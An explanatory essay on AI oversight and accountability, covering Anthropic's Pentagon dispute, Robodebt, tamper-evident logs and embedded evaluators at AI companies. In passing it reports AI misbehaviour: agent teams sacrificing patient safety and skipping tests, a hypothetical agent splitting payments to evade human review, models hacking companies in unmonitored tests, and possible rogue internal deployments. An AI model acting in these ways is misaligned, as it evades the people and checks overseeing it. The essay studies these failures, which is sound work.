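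In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department, and gave Anthropic three days to agree.

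Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused to supply Claude without the limits, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

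Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it due process and gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, a senior official emailed its chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

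The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided the other case for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to prevent military uses the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

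Even Lin's ruling left the department free to drop Anthropic's terms by choosing another supplier, which limits what such a veto can do. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. In an internal memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the safeguards reportedly in that agreement as "safety theater". A company has a real veto only while the buyer can't do without its product, or while its competitors insist on the same limits.

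Refusal can also be very expensive. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its petition for a rehearing, argues that the appeals ruling exposes other companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In Weingast's terms, a government that punishes the first company to resist makes a second company less likely to join the first.

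The government's supporters have a reasonable argument about who should decide. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that the federal court in California gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. One official said Anthropic had suggested that the department phone it in real time to request an exception, which could delay the military's response to an attack.

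Voters also cannot remove Anthropic's executives, as they can a president, but a president who wants wider surveillance can't be relied on to uphold limits on it. An act of Congress that prohibited both uses would have a better claim to legitimacy than one company's terms of service. It would also bind every supplier, and it would last longer because the Pentagon would have to persuade legislators to change it.

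### How long constitutions last

Constitutions are meant to keep some rules out of the reach of those in power. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied those written since 1789 and put their life expectancy at about 19 years. If the risk were constant, that would mean roughly a 5% chance of replacement each year, close to the 4% for two independent offices. The real risk varies, and many constitutions are replaced early. A company that expects its safety charter to last for generations is therefore expecting it to last much longer than most national constitutions.

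Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tended to last longer when more groups took part in writing them and had a stake in keeping them. This fits Weingast's theory, since people are more likely to defend a bargain that benefits them. Detailed constitutions also lasted longer. This may be because detail makes breaches easier to recognise, or because people who have spent years negotiating a text have more to lose by starting again.

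Their third, less intuitive finding was that constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, up to a point. If amendment is nearly impossible, people who want to change one article may have to replace the whole constitution. Similarly, the finance director might scrap the review rules entirely if she needed ten signatures to correct a minor error in them.

These are statistical associations, and stable countries may simply be better at both writing constitutions and keeping them. A constitution can also survive for decades while the government ignores its guarantees.

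### Rules that ought to go

Anything that makes a good rule hard to remove also makes a bad one hard to remove. Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to James Madison that no generation should bind the next, and proposed that every constitution expire after 19 years. The objection is especially strong for AI, where rules go out of date quickly. Anthropic has published nine versions of its scaling policy in less than three years, and not every revision weakened it.

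Requiring two consents, however, delays bad removals more than good ones. Suppose that each of two offices independently has a 20% chance per year of wanting to remove a useful rule and a 50% chance of wanting to remove a harmful one. If only one office has the power to remove rules, a useful rule lasts five years on average and a harmful one lasts two. If both offices must agree, the useful rule lasts 25 years and the harmful one four.

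Keeping a bad rule for two extra years may be worth it if a good rule lasts 20 years longer. The advantage disappears if the offices can't tell good rules from bad ones. It also disappears if only the good rule costs them money, because they may then remove it sooner than the bad one.

A compulsory delay has a smaller downside. If the payments firm had to give its suppliers 90 days' notice before ending review, a harmful rule would stay in place for only three more months. A director who wanted to end review because of one bad month would have time to reconsider, and the suppliers would have time to organise. But delay does little to stop someone who still wants the change after 90 days, and a notice period did not help the inspectors general when the president ignored it.

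A supermajority requirement is a stronger safeguard with greater drawbacks. It allows change when agreement is wide, but it also lets a minority block a necessary repair or demand something in return for its votes. It makes most sense for the decision to abolish a review gate. Requiring a supermajority for every adjustment would give staff a reason to bypass the gate.

Scheduled reviews provide a chance to repeal rules that have become useless. A rule should stay in force unless the review ends it, because otherwise people who want it gone could end it by skipping the review. The payments firm could review its gate every two years and let the head of audit tighten the rules on her own at any time. Loosening them would require both her consent and the board's. This requirement must also cover technical changes that loosen the rules, since a director who cannot abolish the gate might raise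 the threshold for human approval from €1,000 to €10 million.

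## How responsibility is diluted, and attempts to fix it on named people

Requiring several people's consent makes review harder to abolish, but it also lets each of them blame someone else when a payment goes wrong. If nobody expects to answer for a mistake, few people will put much effort or money into preventing one.

### One bad payment, three explanations

Suppose the payments agent sends €8,400 to a fraudster who posed as an existing supplier and provided new bank details. The board wants to know who is responsible.

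An investigation may find that many people contributed and nobody controlled the whole. The developer of the AI model knew that it sometimes treated forged letters as genuine, and mentioned this deep in the documentation. The company that installed the agent didn't pass on the warning. The administrator had exempted existing suppliers from an extra check because the purchasing team asked him to, and the clerk approved a payment that matched its order. Each can defend their own part, and none was responsible for checking whether the parts were safe together. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands" in 1996. An investigator with enough emails and patience could still work out who should have done what.

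Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), described a case in which even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between suitable actions. Normally the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. Neither rule fits a machine that keeps learning after delivery. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation.

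The payments agent would create such a gap if it learned from months of approvals that small payments go through fastest and began to split invoices. It might pay the forged €8,400 invoice in nine parts, each below the €1,000 limit for human review, although nobody at the firm or the developer had imagined this.

Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap. He dismissed human checkers in a footnote, arguing that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to supervise each one. But a supervised machine can still be useful, because a clerk can check a payment in less time than she would need to prepare it. His argument is also narrower than it first appears. Anyone who buys a learning system can foresee that it will do something unexpected, even if nobody could foresee this particular trick. Whoever connected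 this one to a bank account without a limit on daily totals had full control over that decision.

The board may instead blame the clerk, because her name is in the approval log. She had ten seconds to review the payment, and her screen showed the account number but not that it had changed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure without having had real control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

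One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Elish accepts that the pilots made serious errors, but she criticizes American news coverage for concentrating on them and leaving the design and the sensors until the end of the story.

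In another case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. When Uber's software was driving, it disabled the car's original emergency braking, and the company had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors never charged the company, but the operator, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

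Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, plaintiffs and newspapers blamed the manufacturer's software. Elish points out that the failures came to light slowly and that the technicians could not have seen them. People more readily blame an operator after a sudden, public accident in which she appears to have had a chance to intervene, and a log of signed approvals makes every clerk appear to have had that chance.

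These cases need different remedies. Putting one person in charge of the whole arrangement would help where many people each contributed a little. It would not help with surprises from a learning system unless that person's duties included deciding whether such a system should run at all. If the firm puts the clerk in charge, the clerk is still a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little control over.

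### How dilution weakens review

A clerk who expects to share the blame with four other people has little reason to hold up a payment while a colleague waits for the goods. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear another participant apparently having a seizure. Before it ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener reported it, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five such listeners decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it would be 84%, no better than with one listener. A firm that adds reviewers without saying who must act may therefore be no more likely to catch a problem with five reviewers than with one.

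When the clerk is likely to take the blame, the manager also has less reason to keep real review. Suppose replacing real review with ten-second glances raises the yearly chance of a serious fraud from 5% to 30%, and the finance director would lose €100,000 in pay and future earnings if the board blamed her for one. Real review is then worth €25,000 a year to her. If the board would blame the clerk instead in four cases out of five, it is worth only €5,000. A €10,000 bonus for cutting costs would then persuade her to weaken review, but it would not if the board always blamed her.

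Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that the temptation to dilute responsibility arises because producing another AI decision takes almost no resources, while examining a disputed one takes a person's time and expertise. Organisations respond by keeping up the appearance of responsibility, usually with a human reviewer.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Laws that require a human reviewer can dilute responsibility further. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people generally can't perform the checks these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can promote an algorithm as better than human judgment, then answer critics by pointing to the human who checks it.

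Green's clearest legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no use if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that it needs to be good enough for the purpose if it does. Having a judge involved does not show that the score is useful or good enough.

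In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The three companies behind the software blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who attributed the failure to "a horrible investigation" rather than the technology. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the software.

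Green would make institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would first have to show in writing that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, that the algorithm is reliable, and that experiments support any human oversight the agency proposes. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council has discussed and approved it. At the payments firm, the director would have to test whether clerks working at the planned pace catch planted errors before she could cite the clerks as a safeguard.

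This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system and control its budget. Green's evidence that human oversight legitimises bad systems is weaker than his evidence that oversight often fails, because he relies on individual cases for the first claim. Nobody has counted how many flawed systems agencies would have abandoned if they could not have promised a human reviewer. His remedy also depends on honest reports, which a government may not get even from its own officials.

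### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it is among the best-documented cases of a government removing human checks from an automated system. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

To recover overpaid welfare benefits, the Department of Human Services took people's yearly earnings from tax office records and spread them evenly over the year, a method called income averaging. A woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while she received benefits. Averaging would give her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 each time she claimed. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt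 Scheme found that the method was inaccurate and did not comply with social security law.

Compliance officers had previously investigated such discrepancies and contacted the people involved. The online version of the scheme removed that work and left recipients to prove the computer wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts and notifying people (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). The reason was scale, since without the officers the department could make as many interventions in a week as it normally made in a year, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

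Several people knew of the legal problem early. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy and the law, advised that averaging was not consistent with the legislation. The 2015 Cabinet submission still said that the scheme needed no new law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal decisions against averaging and inquiries by oversight agencies did not stop the scheme. In 2018, an outside law firm concluded that averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice as a draft, which made it easier for everyone to carry on as if the question were still open. The Commission later recommended that departments finish such advice within three months or record why they had not.

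Robodebt had no responsibility gap, since anyone with a calculator could have predicted the errors. Responsibility was spread across one department that ran the scheme, another that was in charge of the law, and a tax office that supplied the data. Some individuals also hid what they knew. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people at the Royal Commission's request and took evidence from more than 40 witnesses. NACC's *Monthly update March 2026* (2026) reports that the commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by a member of parliament, identifies them as Mark Withnell, who intentionally misled the other department's officials during work on the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, who intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017.

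According to ACOSS (2026), a welfare organisation, the NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included former prime minister Scott Morrison and former department head Kathryn Campbell. But corruption is a narrow test, and in 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission had already found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, broke the service's code of conduct. It could not punish those who had left.

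Neither Withnell nor Wilson is likely to face trial. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions are not admissible in criminal proceedings and that the remaining evidence was too weak. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that an anti-corruption body can force people to answer questions, but prosecutors can't then use the answers against them. This helped Australia learn a great deal about who did what, but limited its ability to punish them.

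The government cancelled the debts and settled a class action in 2020. The scheme was meant to save money but cost taxpayers a net A$565 million, according to a Royal Commission figure cited in the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted both at least in principle, but an April 2026 opinion article in The New Daily complained that neither existed. The article also described newer systems in which a reviewer who finds a mistake can only have the computer redo the decision.

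Robodebt shows a limit of Green's proposal, because officials did justify the scheme in writing before it began, and misled colleagues in doing so. His requirement for public approval would have helped more, because welfare lawyers could have quickly spotted the flaw in averaging if the department had published its method in 2015.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Little is publicly known so far about a much deadlier case, the strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each decision.

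Accounts of the cause still come from press reports, in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir disputes that its software was at fault and says there is no evidence that it was, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

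Fast Company's *The cost of hollowing out human accountability* reports that US Central Command insists humans make every targeting decision. If so, someone approved this strike, but that person may have had old images and little time. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders could not tell whether that person was careless, badly informed or about to be blamed for a failure they had little control over.

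### Naming a lead in teams of AI agents

Some evidence from AI agents suggests that it helps to name one responsible party. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible with the data provided, and the researchers wanted to see which one the agents would sacrifice.

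With three of the five models, teams compromised safety much more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did. The drop was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to try to fix a danger they had noticed. These differences in behaviour statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage.

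Most of the obvious remedies did not reliably help, including having the agents review one another's work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. Across the models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, and adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32. Without the specification, the safety lead produced uneven results with two models and helped inconsistently in a second task, a news recommender.

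The results resemble those of Darley and Latané, but they don't show what would happen in an office. The agents had no careers to protect and no manager who preferred not to hear bad news. The lead could rewrite anything, whereas a human safety officer often has to ask permission. All five models came from one company. The experiment does suggest that a clear duty matters most when it comes with the power to carry it out. It provides no evidence about punishment, since nobody threatened the lead.

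### Bankers with written duties

Britain has added punishment for senior bankers. After the financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, requires each senior banker to have a written statement of responsibilities, and each bank to keep a map showing who is in charge of what. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can act against the manager responsible for that area, but they must show that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect.

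In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for relying on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. The case closely resembles the purchase of an AI agent. Under the same standard, a finance director who bought one could not defend herself by producing a letter from its developer.

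The evidence on the regime's wider effects is encouraging but weak. In the regulator's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and the evaluation had no comparison group. Fines for senior managers have been rare, which may mean that they behave well or that cases are hard to prove. If only one failure in ten led to the €100,000 loss in the earlier example, real review would be worth €2,500 a year to the director, even less than when the board usually blamed the clerk.

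### Signing the accounts

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their company's accounts and internal controls. An executive who wilfully signs a false certificate faces up to 20 years in prison.

Having to sign can matter to the person who signs, but a signature does not prove what that person knew. Executives at HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, inflated earnings for years. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that senior officers grew worried in 2002 because they would soon have to certify the figures. The finance chief, Weston Smith, signed, but later went to the authorities and pleaded guilty. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, denied knowing of the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, although five former finance chiefs had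 pleaded guilty. A judge in a civil case later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

Studies of many companies have had mixed results. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?*, found no sign that investors reacted to the first certifications. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies manipulated their bookkeeping less after the Act but more often met profit targets by changing business decisions, such as cutting research or advertising, which is harder to challenge. The Act changed many rules at once, so the certifications may have caused only part of these changes. An AI firm could similarly keep perfect records of its reviews of payments above €1,000 while arranging for most payments to fall below that amount.

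### Scapegoats and paperwork

Critics object that naming a person produces a scapegoat, and it does if the firm chooses someone who can't change anything. A clerk with the title "AI oversight officer" can't hire a colleague, slow the agent down or refuse an order from the finance director. The director can hire staff and slow the agent down, so the duty should be hers. She should answer for whether she tested the agent, paid for enough review and kept a way to stop it. She shouldn't answer for every payment that goes wrong, because she might then protect herself by blocking anything unusual, which would delay payments to suppliers.

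The objection about defensive paperwork is stronger. Many executives ask their subordinates to sign certificates before signing their own, which can push responsibility back down to the people with the least control. Knight Capital, the broker with the faulty order router, also had a certificate from its chief executive covering its trading checks. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the chief executive certified that Knight had processes for complying with the rule, but not that its controls complied.

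Some paperwork makes it harder for managers to claim they didn't know about a problem. Suppose a clerk writes to the finance director that she now has ten seconds per payment and can't check account numbers, and the firm's rules require a written answer within two weeks. The director then has to pay for more review or sign a refusal. Robodebt's draft legal advice had the opposite effect, because nobody had to reply to it. The clerk's letter won't do much good if only the director can read it.

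## Outside evaluators, records and whistleblowers

If the finance director is the only person who can read the clerk's letter, she can end careful review and later deny that anyone objected. A penalty deters her only if d, the chance of being caught, is high enough, and d is lowest when nobody outside the firm can see that she has removed oversight. Records, outside inspectors and staff who speak up can all raise d, but people inside the firm can often disable these checks.

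### Records that insiders cannot quietly rewrite

The firm's approval log is a file, and its administrator can edit files. Software can make his edits detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The code for each record is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the record and hᵢ₋₁ is the code of the record before it. If the administrator alters Tuesday's entry for the €8,400 payment, its code no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

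Someone who alters the log can recompute the later codes in seconds, so the firm also has to send the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor, every evening. The outsider can't learn anything about the payments from the code, but when she asks for the log a year later, she can recompute the chain and check that it produces the codes she received.

This method detects later changes to the log, but not an entry that was false from the start or a payment that was never logged. To catch those, the auditor needs a record that the firm doesn't control, such as the bank's statement. The administrator can also switch the log off, and then no code arrives that evening. The missing code helps only if the auditor notices it and someone is required to answer her.

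In 2015, Google used public logs of this kind to discover that the security company Symantec had issued improper certificates. Browsers rely on companies like Symantec to certify websites' identities, and anyone can look up the certificates in Certificate Transparency, a system of hash-linked logs. Google found one for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec reported 23 improper test certificates, but Google soon found more in the logs. Symantec then searched again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Google).

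Google told Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016, or Chrome might warn people away from the websites of Symantec's customers. Symantec could hardly refuse, because Google controls Chrome. The payments firm's auditor has no such power unless a contract or law gives it to her.

AI agents also produce far more records than clerks do, so investigators use other AI models to search those records. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI, who called the tools investigators had used on one set of agents' records "super, super unreliable".

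### Safeguards missing inside the company

An outsider who tests only the finished product may never see where oversight has lapsed. At a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026, Chan said that models running inside AI companies haven't necessarily had much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents but did not name a specific case.

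The companies' own admissions are stronger evidence. Gioino reports that OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face hack, and that its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic said its Claude models hacked three companies in tests run without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions.

A company can have a good reason to switch off some safeguards in a test, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can record an attack without preventing the model from attempting it. But monitoring takes computing power and staff time, and customers can't tell whether the company is monitoring a model they have never used.

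Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company operates, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. An evaluator has to observe the company at work to check these procedures.

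METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried a broader inspection in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. The companies gave METR more direct access than earlier evaluators had received, but METR needed their approval to disclose non-public information.

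### Evaluators by invitation

In September 2026, after the summer's escapes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei also wants a law to require embedded evaluators, but for now each company negotiates its own terms.

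In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives many of the terms. On 16 November, OpenAI named four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which specialise in evaluating AI models, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

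| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams; staff encouraged to talk to them | Selected models, data and records for each project; Apollo can talk freely only to pre-approved staff |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Apollo: whether models work against their developers; METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; Goodfire: monitoring and debugging training |
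| Control over publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture; METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Confidential or non-public information; Apollo and Transluce may say how redactions affected their conclusions |
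| Delay | Time for Anthropic to check for redactions | OpenAI may ask for time to fix problems first |
| Funding | No payment for METR's first assessment, but free use of Anthropic's models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Termination | Anthropic can withdraw the access | Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months |

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had told outside assessors in September that it wanted time to fix the problems they found before they published. Such a delay is reasonable when a report would show attackers a flaw they could use. It is harder to justify when the finding is that staff had switched off a monitor, because the company can correct that in an afternoon.

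The OpenAI agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's staff get raw records of the models' reasoning, which outsiders seldom see, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this isn't comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "tell you what you're missing". She complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

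The public may not learn what employees tell Apollo either. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Apollo explained that it can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was a misunderstanding or a fact more important than anything in the report.

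OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them and the partners are credible, but he considers them a retreat from Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

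The restriction on internal-only models is probably the most damaging, because those models may run without the usual safeguards. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. If the committee does nothing, the public may never learn that there was a problem.

### What METR could and couldn't publish

METR's first long stay at Anthropic shows how much outside evaluators can learn from inside access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for oversight because faster development leaves people less time to check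 each new model.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it left out doubts that readers would have wanted to know about.

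METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said it was plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic interprets its own thresholds, so a second opinion from someone who has read the private evidence is valuable.

The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Anthropic's scores on one group of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Readers can examine this part of the reasoning but not most of the rest, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR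 had found most informative, as METR disclosed in the report.

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. These terms were still less restrictive than those for an earlier review by METR staff. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, though it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions.

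A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the redacted material could help other AI developers move faster. White conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

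Byrne has the better argument on this point. If the only danger is that competitors will read the report, giving the committee a confidential copy is much less risky than publishing it. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but it would then need to explain why it can trust METR's staff and not a few members of parliament.

### What bank examiners have

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Both work on site, but the examiners get their powers from statute. In the United States, a federal examiner can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination faces up to five years in prison. The regulator can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. The bank must pay fees for this supervision, but it can't choose or dismiss its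 examiners. A senior examiner who leaves the regulator has to wait a year before taking a job at a bank she supervised.

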